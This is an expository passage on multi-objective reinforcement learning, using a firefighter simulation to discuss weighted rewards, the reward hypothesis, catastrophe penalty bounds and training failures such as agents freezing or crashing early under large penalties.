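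The returns change smoothly partly because these agents act with some randomness. They choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, so a small change in the weights slightly changes many probabilities. An agent that always took the best action would behave identically over a range of weights and then switch abruptly, as with the three plans above.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

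Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also inferred an agent's weights from its behaviour. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes how an agent with those weights would act. It then compares how often the imagined agent and the real one take each action in each state over 50 steps. If the imagined agent collects more proximity reward than the real one, the algorithm lowers the weight on proximity, and if it collects less, it raises the weight. It repeats this until the two agents behave alike.

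In the fire simulation, this method recovered all six pairs of weights to three decimal places when the algorithm had the true rewards. With rewards inferred from comparisons between episodes, the weights were still within 0.002. But the algorithm had the agent's exact policy to match, whereas someone studying a real firefighter would have to estimate how often the firefighter takes each action from a limited number of incidents.

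A second simulation showed that inferred weights can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what someone values. Simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet these weights led to virtually the same routes. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so a driver who wants to save fuel chooses much the same routes as one who wants to save time. The error would matter if conditions changed, for instance if a new road saved time but used more fuel.

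### People with different weights

In their paper on groups, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people broadly agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Each simulated person compares pairs of episodes, once for each value and once overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's overall choices. It then adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the choices better, and repeats both steps. Each cluster gets its own policy.

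To create a population for the fire, the researchers tried 50 evenly spaced weightings, which produced only five different points on the Pareto front, and simulated three people for each point. Their algorithm found four or five clusters in every run, and the clusters' weights correctly predicted about 97 percent of the individual comparisons. On average, fewer than half of the clusters' policies were exactly on the true front, though they were generally close. Every simulated person's preferences were a weighted sum, so the experiment can't show how the method would handle people whose preferences have another form.

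Separate policies suit a route planner, which can serve each driver differently. A fire brigade usually needs one protocol for everyone, so someone still has to reconcile the clusters. Suppose half the brigade wants w = 0.3 and half wants w = 0.9. The average, 0.6, leads to the six-action plan of the three in the table above. Each half would rank that plan second, well ahead of the other half's favourite. Averaging works here because a plan in the middle does well on both objectives.

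### Compromises that no weight selects

Now suppose the three available policies have returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal, and (4, 4) is the compromise between the two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w on the objectives, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores 5 or more, and (4, 4) never has the highest score. A designer who searched for the compromise by adjusting w would see the agent switch from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5.

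On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two points, in a concave part of the front. As Vamplew and colleagues note, no linear weighting favours a policy there. This may partly explain why 50 weightings gave only five points in one experiment, while the Pareto algorithm found 50 protocols in the other. However, the experiments aren't directly comparable, because the paper on groups uses no discounting and gives aggressive suppression 0.7 for proximity, not 0.5.

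One objection is that a designer could toss a coin before each incident to choose between following (10, 0) and (0, 10). The average return would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, so someone who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by using a weighted sum. But half of the incidents would score 0 on professionalism and the other half 0 on proximity. A brigade that wants to handle every incident acceptably has good reason to prefer (4, 4).

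### Thresholds and diminishing returns

One option for a designer who wants (4, 4) is to set a threshold for each objective, such as at least 3, and use the weighted sum only to compare the policies that pass. Here only (4, 4) passes. Thresholds are easy to explain, but the designer has to choose them and accept that a score of 2.9 fails while 3.0 passes. The designer also needs a fallback for when no policy passes.

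The designer can also use a *concave utility*, a function that rises less with each further unit of return. If the designer adds the square roots of the two returns, (10, 0) scores √10 + 0 = 3.16 and (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4. This also makes the agent *risk-averse*. A certain return of 5 is worth √5 = 2.24, but a coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth only half of √10, or 1.58. Negative returns, which the firefighter table allows, have no real square root, so a designer would need a different curve there.

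The designer also has to decide whether to apply the curve to each episode or to the average over many episodes. If it applies to each episode, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is worth 3.16, less than the 4 that (4, 4) is worth. If it applies to the average, (5, 5), the coin toss is worth 2√5 = 4.47, more than (4, 4). A brigade that wants every incident to be balanced therefore has to apply the curve to each episode.

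Training becomes harder because step scores no longer add up to the episode score. Under the square-root rule, one more unit of professionalism adds 0.41 if the agent has earned 1 so far, but only 0.16 if it has earned 9. The best action therefore depends on what the agent has already earned, which the five-part state of the fire simulation doesn't include. The designer can add running totals to the state, but this multiplies the 400 states by the number of totals the agent can reach.

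Complicated rules are also harder to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider combining the values with a neural network, but warn that this would seriously harm interpretability. They suggest weights that depend on context, so that a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. A fire brigade could likewise give proximity more weight while people are inside and professionalism more weight once the building is empty. The rewards can still be summed step by step, because the state already records how many people are inside. However, an agent could learn to bring the last person out earlier or later than it should, just to change which weights apply.

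### Is one reward enough?

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, called a *scalar* reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They also held, as quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities".

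Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar can represent a weighted sum, but object that a weighted sum can't select policies in concave regions. They add that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, in which a lower objective counts only between options that tie on the higher one. Silver and colleagues had treated methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry and methods for vectors also cover it. They agree that some abilities, such as imitation, need only a scalar reward. But they also worry that even if a scalar reward could produce a very capable AI system, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

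The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The objection about concave regions applies to weighted sums, not to every scalar. For example, a designer could give the agent no reward until the end of the episode, then a reward equal to the sum of the two square roots. This is a single number, and (4, 4) maximizes it. But this final reward depends on the whole episode, whereas a reward table of the kind used here scores each step from the current state, the action and its immediate result. A reward with this restriction is called a *Markov reward*, and there are proofs of what it can't express.

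*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that in some environments no Markov reward captures the designer's intended task. For example, suppose a brigade wants a firefighter to use the same method on both floors of a building, either containing the fire on both or suppressing it aggressively on both. If the state doesn't record what happened on the first floor, each method earns a fixed reward on each floor, which makes four rewards in all. The two consistent plans together use each of these rewards once, and so do the two inconsistent plans. The two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the consistent plans can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a task and construct one if it can.

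Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that if a ranking of policies depends only on their expected returns on several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce it only if it is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum of those returns. This is because choosing between two policies by a coin toss always gives an expected return halfway between theirs, which rules out nonlinear combinations.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences over possible histories exactly when those preferences satisfy five conditions. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns time.

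| Condition | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person ranks any two options or is indifferent between them | "There is no saying how much caution a rescue is worth" |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Rating (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally but preferring a coin toss between them |
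| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of incapacitation, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by that step's discount factor | Valuing a rescue less because the episode already has a high proximity score |

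The theorem explains why the square-root rule needs running totals. When the rule is applied to each episode, it meets the first four conditions and fails only the last, and including the totals in the state fixes that failure. No such fix exists for incomplete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success, but notes that anyone who accepts it can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. If a brigade's members believe that professionalism and proximity can't be measured on a common scale, any value of w imposes an exchange rate they don't accept. Choosing from the Pareto front then represents their position more faithfully.

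Hard limits conflict with the continuity condition. Suppose one plan is quick but might incapacitate the firefighter, while another is slower and safe. Continuity requires some probability of incapacitation at which the two plans are equally good, and below which the quick plan is better. For a brigade with a hard constraint against incapacitation, no such probability exists. Any scalar reward with finite values implies one, and increasing the penalty for incapacitation only lowers it.

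## How large a penalty for catastrophe must be

When transitions are deterministic, as in the firefighter simulation, each course of action either ends in disaster or doesn't, so the probability at which a gamble becomes worth taking doesn't matter. The designer can calculate a penalty large enough to make every disastrous course score below every safe one.

### A penalty that outweighs everything else

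Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a disaster ends the episode with a one-off penalty P. The most tempting disastrous course earns r_max on each of k steps before the penalty arrives. Its return is

r_max(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) − γᵏP = r_max(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏP

The least attractive safe course earns r_min on every step forever, which comes to r_min/(1 − γ). Even this course beats the disastrous one if

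P > [(r_max − r_min)/γᵏ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the agent takes two rewarded steps before the disaster, the penalty P must exceed about 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.7 and about 104 when γ is 0.99.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) proved an equivalent result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. In their version, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C on every later step, which equals a one-off penalty of C/(1 − γ). They assume that transitions are deterministic, that rewards have known limits and that the designer can list the unsafe states. The designer doesn't have to list the *irrecoverable* states, which aren't unsafe themselves but lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. For example, a car is in an irrecoverable state when it is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian.

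The proof also needs a limit, H*, on how many steps can pass between an irrecoverable state and the disaster. Without one, an agent could put off the disaster for longer and longer while it collected rewards, and no fixed penalty would outweigh them. And the guarantee covers only an agent that actually finds the policy with the highest return. (The lemma has H* where the bound above has k. Strictly, k should be H* + 1, because the action that leads into the irrecoverable state earns a reward too.)

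Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derived a threshold for a penalty that is added to the ordinary reward. With the same rewards, two steps and γ = 0.7, their formula gives 11.3. This is exactly 1 more than the 10.3 needed when the penalty replaces the reward, because the fatal step can still earn an ordinary reward of up to 1. They also showed that exceeding the threshold does no harm in principle, because the best policy is then the same best safe policy, however large the penalty.

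### Delay and discounting

The next table applies the bound to rewards between −1 and 1.

| Rewarded steps before the penalty (k) | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 104 |
| 8 | 112 | 36 | 117 |
| 20 | 8,352 | 155 | 145 |

The minimum penalty can be large when the discount factor γ is either low or high. A low γ shrinks a distant penalty, so at γ = 0.7 a disaster twenty steps away needs a penalty in the thousands. When γ is high, the negative rewards from a long run of bad but safe steps add up. At γ = 0.99, a safe course that earns −1 per step forever is worth −100, so the penalty must exceed 100 even if it arrives immediately.

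Massiani and colleagues illustrate both effects with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 per unit of time while falling, until it hits the floor and breaks. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time and falling takes one. Their formula requires a penalty of about 59 if the robot's planning horizon is 0.2 units, 4.4 if it is 1 unit and 5.4 if it is 10 units. A very short-sighted robot gives little weight to the penalty for hitting the floor, while a far-sighted one gives full weight to the reward it loses crossing the shelf.

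It is therefore better to penalise early. If a burning floor always gives way a few steps after someone walks onto it, the penalty for walking onto it can be much smaller than a penalty for the fall would have to be. Massiani and colleagues likewise advise penalising the earlier of any two states when one leads to the other and failure is unavoidable from both.

A designer who wants to keep −1 as the lowest reward can shrink the other rewards instead. If the penalty is given on the fatal step itself (k = 0), a single −1 is enough when all ordinary rewards lie within ±(1 − γ), which is ±0.3 at γ = 0.7 and ±0.01 at γ = 0.99.

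### Why −1 is enough in the firefighter table

The firefighter table does not seem to meet this bound. No state in the original simulation is irrecoverable, because the agent can always choose an action that injures nobody, and the override applies at the fatal step. So k = 0, and at γ = 0.7 the penalty must be above 3.3, but the table sets it at 1.

However, the bound assumes the worst table possible within the limits, in which acting safely earns −1 at every step forever. In the firefighter table, safe work earns positive scores. From any state in which the episode is still running, the agent can contain the fire until it is out and then evacuate whoever remains. Under the original injury rules, none of these steps hurts the firefighter, and each scores above 0 on both values. A fatal step scores −1 and ends the episode. The safe course is therefore better for every weighting of the two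 values and every discount factor, so an agent that maximises its return never chooses incapacitation, and the same would be true with an override of 0.

In the opening scenario, with γ = 0.7, going by proximity alone leads to three unprepared rescues. These return 1 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 1.21, because the third incapacitates the firefighter. The seven-action plan, which stops to contain the fire after two rescues, returns 2.47. Without the override, the third reckless rescue would keep its reward and the total would be 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19, still below 2.47. Ending the episode is therefore enough to make the seven-action plan better, because the agent loses the fourth rescue and the rewards for putting out the fire. The override widens the margin from 0.28 to 1.26.

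The lost future matters less when little work is left. Take a Severe fire with one person inside, poor knowledge, equipment not ready and a moderately injured firefighter, for whom the next injury is incapacitating. Without the override, an immediate rescue would earn 1.0 for proximity and end the episode. The best safe plan is to contain the fire three times, evacuate the last person, contain the fire once more and then suppress it aggressively. It returns

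0.2 + 0.14 + 0.098 + 0.343 + 0.048 + 0.084 = 0.91

so the agent would sacrifice the firefighter for a gain of 0.09. With the override the same rescue scores −1.

Of the 400 states, this is the only one in which the override changes the best decision at γ = 0.7, and only when professionalism has a weight below about 4 percent, since the safe plan earns far more professionalism. From the standard start, where the fire never becomes Severe, the override does not change the best policy. At γ = 0.75 it does not change the best decision in any state, because the delayed rescue keeps more of its value.

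### The same disaster in the other two versions

The training version by Osman and colleagues ends the episode at incapacitation and has no override. Under its harsher injury rule, every unprepared rescue does harm. Together, these features let the agent earn more reward by collapsing than by continuing.

When only proximity counts and γ = 0.7, the best course from the standard start is to contain the fire once and then carry out three unprepared rescues, for a return of 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 1.73. The third rescue incapacitates the firefighter with one person still inside. The best course that avoids incapacitation has the same containment step and first two rescues, but the firefighter then prepares the equipment, updates knowledge, brings out the other two people and puts out the fire. It returns only 1.56.

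Of the Pareto-optimal courses the program could show trainees at this discount factor, the one with the most proximity would have the firefighter collapse and leave someone behind. Restoring the override would fix this by cutting that course's return from 1.73 to 1.05. Raising γ to 0.99 would also work, because the fourth rescue would then be worth nearly as much as the first.

The proximity column is part of the problem, because it deducts points for the preparation that keeps the firefighter safe and gives full credit for the fatal rescue. Massiani and colleagues found that both kinds of reward raise the penalty a designer must set for catastrophe. They simulated a satellite that had to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range.

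| Reward in the satellite example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target, however fast the satellite is moving | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, and a charge for thrust | 136 |

The second reward is positive even when the satellite can no longer avoid failure, and the third is negative in some safe states. A designer can therefore often lower the penalty needed by changing the ordinary rewards. In the training version, for example, raising the two preparation scores to 0 would increase the value of the safe course from 1.56 to about 1.72, almost equal to that of the fatal one.

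In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the override but don't end the episode when the firefighter collapses. Health never recovers, so the firefighter stays incapacitated and scores −1 on every step from the collapse until the 50 steps run out. Without discounting, an agent that collapses on its third rescue scores 1 + 1 − 48 = −46 for proximity, compared with 4.9 for the seven-action plan.

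This works only because an agent that has finished the job can avoid losing points. Going up or down the stairs scores 0, so it can spend the remaining steps on the staircase. Without the two stair actions, a successful firefighter would soon have only pointless actions left, at −1 each, and would lose as much per step as one that had collapsed.

A recurring penalty also adds up to less the later the collapse happens. The total penalty is 48 for a collapse on step 3 but only 1 for a collapse on step 50. With the override, a fatal rescue on the last step still scores −1, which is worse than taking the stairs. With an additive penalty of −1, that rescue would tie with taking the stairs on proximity reward.

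The agents in this version choose with some randomness, so a larger penalty makes fatal actions rarer even when the safe action is already the best one. They would take a fatal action worth −1 about a seventh as often as a safe action worth 0.91, but would almost never take a fatal action worth −46.

### When disaster is a matter of chance

In all these calculations the fatal step is certain to be fatal. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds and scores 1, or fails and scores −L, while abstaining scores 0. If the probability of failure is p, the attempt is worth (1 − p) − pL on average. This equals 0 when

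p = 1/(1 + L)

Suppose an agent gains 1 if an action succeeds, loses L if it causes a catastrophe, and gets 0 if it doesn't act. The agent accepts any risk of catastrophe below 1/(1 + L), its *indifference point*. This limit is 50 percent at L = 1 and about 1 percent at L = 100. To lower it to one in 10,000, the designer needs L = 9,999.

The override of −1 therefore stops being a hard constraint once outcomes are uncertain. In the Severe fire with one person inside, suppose an immediate rescue incapacitates the firefighter with probability p and otherwise does no harm. Success is worth 1.44, including the later rewards for putting out the fire, and the safe plan is worth 0.91. If success is worth S, the alternative is worth A and the override is −L, the two plans have equal expected value when p = (S − A)/(S + L), which here is 0.53/2.44, or about 22 percent. An agent that weighed only proximity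 would accept a risk of collapse up to that level rather than contain the fire first. With an override of −100, it would accept only about 0.5 percent.

A single value of L doesn't set a fixed limit on risk, because the agent accepts more risk when it could save more people. At L = 100, it accepts a risk of up to about 1 percent to save one person, and up to 4/104, or 3.8 percent, if the same gamble would save four. Many designers would want this, but it trades the firefighter's safety against rescues, which a hard constraint is supposed to rule out.

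Small risks also accumulate. An agent that accepts a 0.9 percent risk in each of 100 separate incidents has about a 60 percent chance of causing at least one collapse. Each risk is below the indifference point for L = 100, but the formula does not account for the cumulative risk.

Delay weakens the penalty. If an action earns 1 now and may cause a disaster ten steps later, a penalty of 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.7 is worth only 2.8 at the time of the decision, so the agent would accept a risk of disaster of up to 35 percent.

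### Why a finite guarantee needs a gap

A designer might give up on zero risk and ask only that the agent always choose the least risky policy available. Suppose a quick plan earns G more than a careful one in ordinary rewards, and its probability of disaster is higher by Δ. The careful plan has the higher return only if PΔ exceeds G, so the penalty must satisfy

P > G/Δ

If the quick plan earns 1 more, the penalty must exceed 10 when the gap in risk is 10 percentage points, 1,000 when it is a tenth of a point, and a million when it is one in a million. No single penalty works for every possible gap. In a world with finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero gap in risk between fixed policies, so some finite penalty is enough. But the designer has to know how small that gap is, and it may be very small in a simulation with many random events.

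Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a general formula for undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Written as a positive number, their "Minmax penalty" is

P = (r_max − r_min) × D/C

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. With rewards from −1 to 1 and D = 50, the penalty is 100 if C = 1 and 10,000 if C = 0.01. If the agent's choices make no difference to its safety, C is 0 and no penalty can make it safer.

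C has to mean the smallest difference above zero, because otherwise two equally safe policies would make it zero in almost any world. The firefighter table is a counterexample to the claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe. There C is 1 and D is at least 8, so the formula gives at least 16, but a penalty of 1 is enough. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough whatever the ordinary rewards are. A designer who knows those rewards may need a far smaller one. Since D and C are hard to calculate in a large simulation, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty while it learns.

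Thomas and colleagues encountered the need for a gap between the risks of safe and irrecoverable actions when they sketched an extension of their bound to random worlds. They call an action safe if the agent can keep its later chance of disaster below some level p, and irrecoverable otherwise. They assume that any irrecoverable action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound divides by qγᴴ − p. But as they note, q can't be larger than p, so with γ below 1 the divisor is negative and no penalty satisfies the condition they need. This happens because an action with a risk just over p may earn much more than one with a risk just under p.

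The argument uses two risk levels instead of one. Acceptable actions carry a risk of disaster of at most p, unacceptable ones cause disaster within H steps with probability at least q, and qγᴴ must be larger than p. For rewards from −1 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 2 and p = 1 percent, the one-off penalty must exceed about 5,000 if q is 5 percent and about 20,500 if q is 2 percent. The comparable figure for deterministic outcomes was 104. There is no guarantee for actions with risks between the two levels, so the designer must be willing to accept either choice there.

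A penalty is even less suitable if the designer wants to permit a certain amount of risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and then leads to disaster. The designer allows the action at most 10 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.1, the agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 10 percent. The designer has to impose that limit as a separate constraint on probability.

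### Infinite penalties

An infinite penalty seems to express a hard constraint exactly, since no finite reward can make up for it. It works as intended if the agent has at least one option with no risk of catastrophe, because the agent then chooses among the risk-free options and ignores the rest.

If the penalty for catastrophe is infinite and every course carries some risk of it, every course has an expected return of minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use the example of climbers planning a route up Mount Everest. Every route could kill them, and they place infinite value on their lives, so a reckless route and a careful one have the same expected return.

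Their solution is a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost, averaged over the attempts that succeed, only to break ties. In their setting, maximising the probability of reaching the goal also minimises the probability of ending in a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can't be reached. The planner first computes the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state. It then discards every action that falls short of that probability and minimises cost with the actions that remain.

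Kolobov and colleagues also proved that each problem of this kind has a threshold above which every finite penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one. In a small example, one action costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of ending in a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty D for the dead end, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5D. The planner chooses the first action if D is below 4 and the second if D is above 4. At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so an algorithm may return either one, even though the first fails half the time.

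They knew of no principled way to find the threshold, but thought it was easy to guess in practice. In their tests on two standard sets of planning problems, a penalty of 500 gave the right policy every time, and the finite-penalty version ran at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. They chose the penalties by inspecting each problem, so there is no special reason to use 500 elsewhere.

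A finite penalty below the threshold may also lead the agent to give up. If every way forward is expected to lose more than D, the agent scores better by failing at once. Kolobov and colleagues accept this and let the planner take the penalty D and stop. Their example is a traveller with a concert ticket who forgets about the concert until the day itself. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time, but missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a cheaper flight with a risky connection makes more sense. In a fire brigade, by the same arithmetic, an agent with enough negatively scored work ahead of it would do best by collapsing early. The published firefighter table avoids this only because it gives safe work positive scores.

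The main problem with an infinite penalty is that the agent will give up any amount of ordinary reward for any reduction in risk. Suppose one plan saves four people and carries a 1 percent risk that the firefighter collapses. Another saves nobody and carries a 0.9 percent risk, perhaps because the firefighter still has to stand near the building. An agent with an infinite penalty chooses the second plan. It would do the same if the first plan saved four hundred people, or if the difference in risk were one in a billion. Proximity would affect the choice only between plans with exactly the same risk, and such ties are rare in a simulation with realistic randomness.

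A large enough finite penalty leads to the same choice as an infinite one. If each person saved is worth 1 and a collapse is worth −L, the first plan is worth 4 − 0.01L and the second −0.009L, so the agent saves the four people only if L is below 4,000. A designer who wants the rescue has to keep L below that, and so accepts that saving four people is worth an extra one-in-a-thousand risk to the firefighter.

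## Training an agent under a large penalty

The size of a penalty determines which policy has the highest return, but the agent still has to find that policy. During training it relies on *value estimates*, which are continually updated predictions of the return from each state. The agent forms its early estimates while acting almost at random, so a penalty that a well-trained agent would rarely incur can dominate them.

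### Doing nothing

Suppose a rescue attempt earns 1 if it works and −100 if the firefighter collapses, while holding back earns 0. A practised agent fails once in a thousand attempts, so each attempt is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.90 on average. A beginner fails one time in five, so each attempt is worth 0.8 − 20 = −19.2. The beginner therefore learns to hold back, stops practising, and never learns that a careful attempt is worth making.

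The original firefighter table mostly prevents this, because it has no action for waiting and pointless actions score −1. In the 1,200-state version, the stairs score 0, so an agent that has learned to avoid the large penalty could spend the whole episode on the staircase.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the best policy acted on 46.9 percent of cases and abstained on the rest, but a learner with an error penalty of 4.5 learned to abstain on all of them. Suppose a success adds 1 to the reward and an error subtracts 4.5. Acting then has an expected reward of 0.45 when the chance of success is 0.9 and −3.4 when it is 0.2. If both kinds of case are equally common, an agent that can't yet tell them apart loses about 1.5 per action on average. This can lead it to always abstain, and then it gets no more rewards from which to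 learn the difference. An alternative that handled abstention through the agent's reports instead of its actions achieved 97 percent of the best policy's utility.

Limits on failure can have the same effect as penalties. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that caps expected failures. As the cap tightened, failures fell and the agent became more conservative. At a cap of 0.01, it did not move at all. The researchers attribute this to the heavy penalties the agent received early in training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a broader version of the problem, in which existing methods under hard safety limits either break the limits or achieve very little of the task.

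The designer has to plot how often the agent completes the task as well as how often it fails. If the agent freezes, its failure rate drops to almost zero, which can look like success. Its return levels off at whatever it gets for doing nothing, and its episodes usually run to the time limit.

One remedy is to start with a policy that can already do the task, learned from demonstrations or under a milder penalty. Another is to reset the agent's learning so that its early experience has less influence. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* found that resets caused significantly more failures during training. That would be a serious objection with a real robot, but in a simulation the extra failures only use computing time.

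Designers can also charge the agent for every step. This makes idleness unattractive, but it makes a quick disaster more attractive.

### Ending the episode early

Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1 and a disaster gives −5. A skilled agent reaches the goal in 20 steps for a return of 1 − 2 = −1, which is much better than −5. An unskilled agent that wanders for 100 steps gets −10, so it can improve its return by heading straight for the disaster. The disaster penalty therefore has to exceed the loss an unskilled agent would expect from wandering, which may be far more than the total step penalty under the best plan.

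In the training curves, the return rises and the episodes get shorter while the failure rate stays high. The designer can easily mistake shorter episodes for efficiency, so episodes that end at the goal should be counted separately from those that end in disaster.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not observe. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, an agent with only a collision penalty ended up colliding every time. Hao does not give the cause, but until the agent had found the bonus of 5 for reaching the goal, it may well have lost the least reward by hitting a pillar at once. The penalty for each step was 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, while the penalty for a collision was only 0.2.

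Hao's solution was to let the episode continue after a collision, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The agent can then no longer end the episode early by crashing, but rewards it collects after the collision can make up for the penalty. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) describes a compromise for robot navigation. The robot drives on after a collision, up to a fixed number of collisions, but the learning algorithm treats each one as the end of the episode when it updates the value estimates. The full penalty then counts against the action that caused the crash, and the robot can still practise in the places where crashes happen.

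### ROSARL and the Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a small example of this problem to motivate ROSARL (Reward-Only Safe Reinforcement Learning). An agent starts in state s₀ and can finish in a safe goal, s₃, or an unsafe state, s₁. One action leads straight to s₁, and the other leads through s₂ to s₃. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering s₁ gives the same reward, the unsafe route returns −1 and the safe one −2, so the best policy is to take the unsafe route. The safe route becomes best only when the penalty for entering s₁ exceeds 2.

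They then add randomness. With probability p, the agent's first action has the effect of the other action, and each attempt to move from s₂ to the goal fails with probability p. The safe route now takes longer on average, so the penalty has to be larger.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a policy as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, regardless of the task's other rewards. Their formula for it, (r_max − r_min) × D/C, rises with the longest expected episode, D, because the agent may give up ordinary reward on every step to stay safe. It also rises as the controllability, C, falls, because the penalty favours the safer policy only in proportion to how much that policy lowers the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

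In the small example, D is 2 and C is 1 − 2p for any p below one half. The penalty required for this task is (2 − p)/(1 − p), which can be compared with the formula.

| p | Penalty needed in this task | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 10 |

The less control the agent has, the more the formula overshoots. In a 2024 revision, Nangue Tasse and colleagues no longer present the formula as exact and use D and C only to bound the Minmax penalty. They also proved that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

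Their algorithm therefore estimates a penalty from what the agent has learned so far. After each step it does the following:

1. It updates the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received.
2. It updates the lowest and highest value estimates the agent has had for any state, counting those rewards as well.
3. It sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values, or to the size of the lowest reward if that is larger.
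4. If the step ended in an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the penalty before the agent learns from the step.

The last step is an override rule, like the one in the firefighter table, except that the penalty changes during training. The penalty equals the gap between the highest and lowest values so far, so if they range from −1.2 to 1, it is 2.2. As accidents lower the value of states near the danger, the gap widens and the penalty grows.

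The algorithm sets no upper limit on the penalty, which could cause trouble in worlds with irrecoverable states. If a robot is moving too fast to stop, for example, every action in its current state is fatal, and the value of that state approaches minus the penalty. If the highest value is above 0, the gap between the two values is then larger than the penalty. The algorithm therefore raises the penalty, which lowers the state's value and widens the gap again, and this cycle can keep repeating.

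Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a grid with a patch of lava, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. A random action replaced the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time. Over 70 runs with Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action, fixed penalties near 0 produced unsafe policies, while penalties near 5 slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made random actions more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

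In the main test, a simulated robot had to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards, which it sensed with a simplified lidar. Hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. The three baselines, each run ten times, were TRPO (a standard training method) and two methods that limit a separate cost, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, both with the limit set to zero. All three earned high returns over short episodes that often ended in collisions. TRPO with the estimated penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, though its return was somewhat lower.

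The robot experiment can't separate the benefit of estimating the penalty from the benefit of having a larger one, because plain TRPO kept the reward of −1 for a collision and no baseline used a larger fixed penalty.

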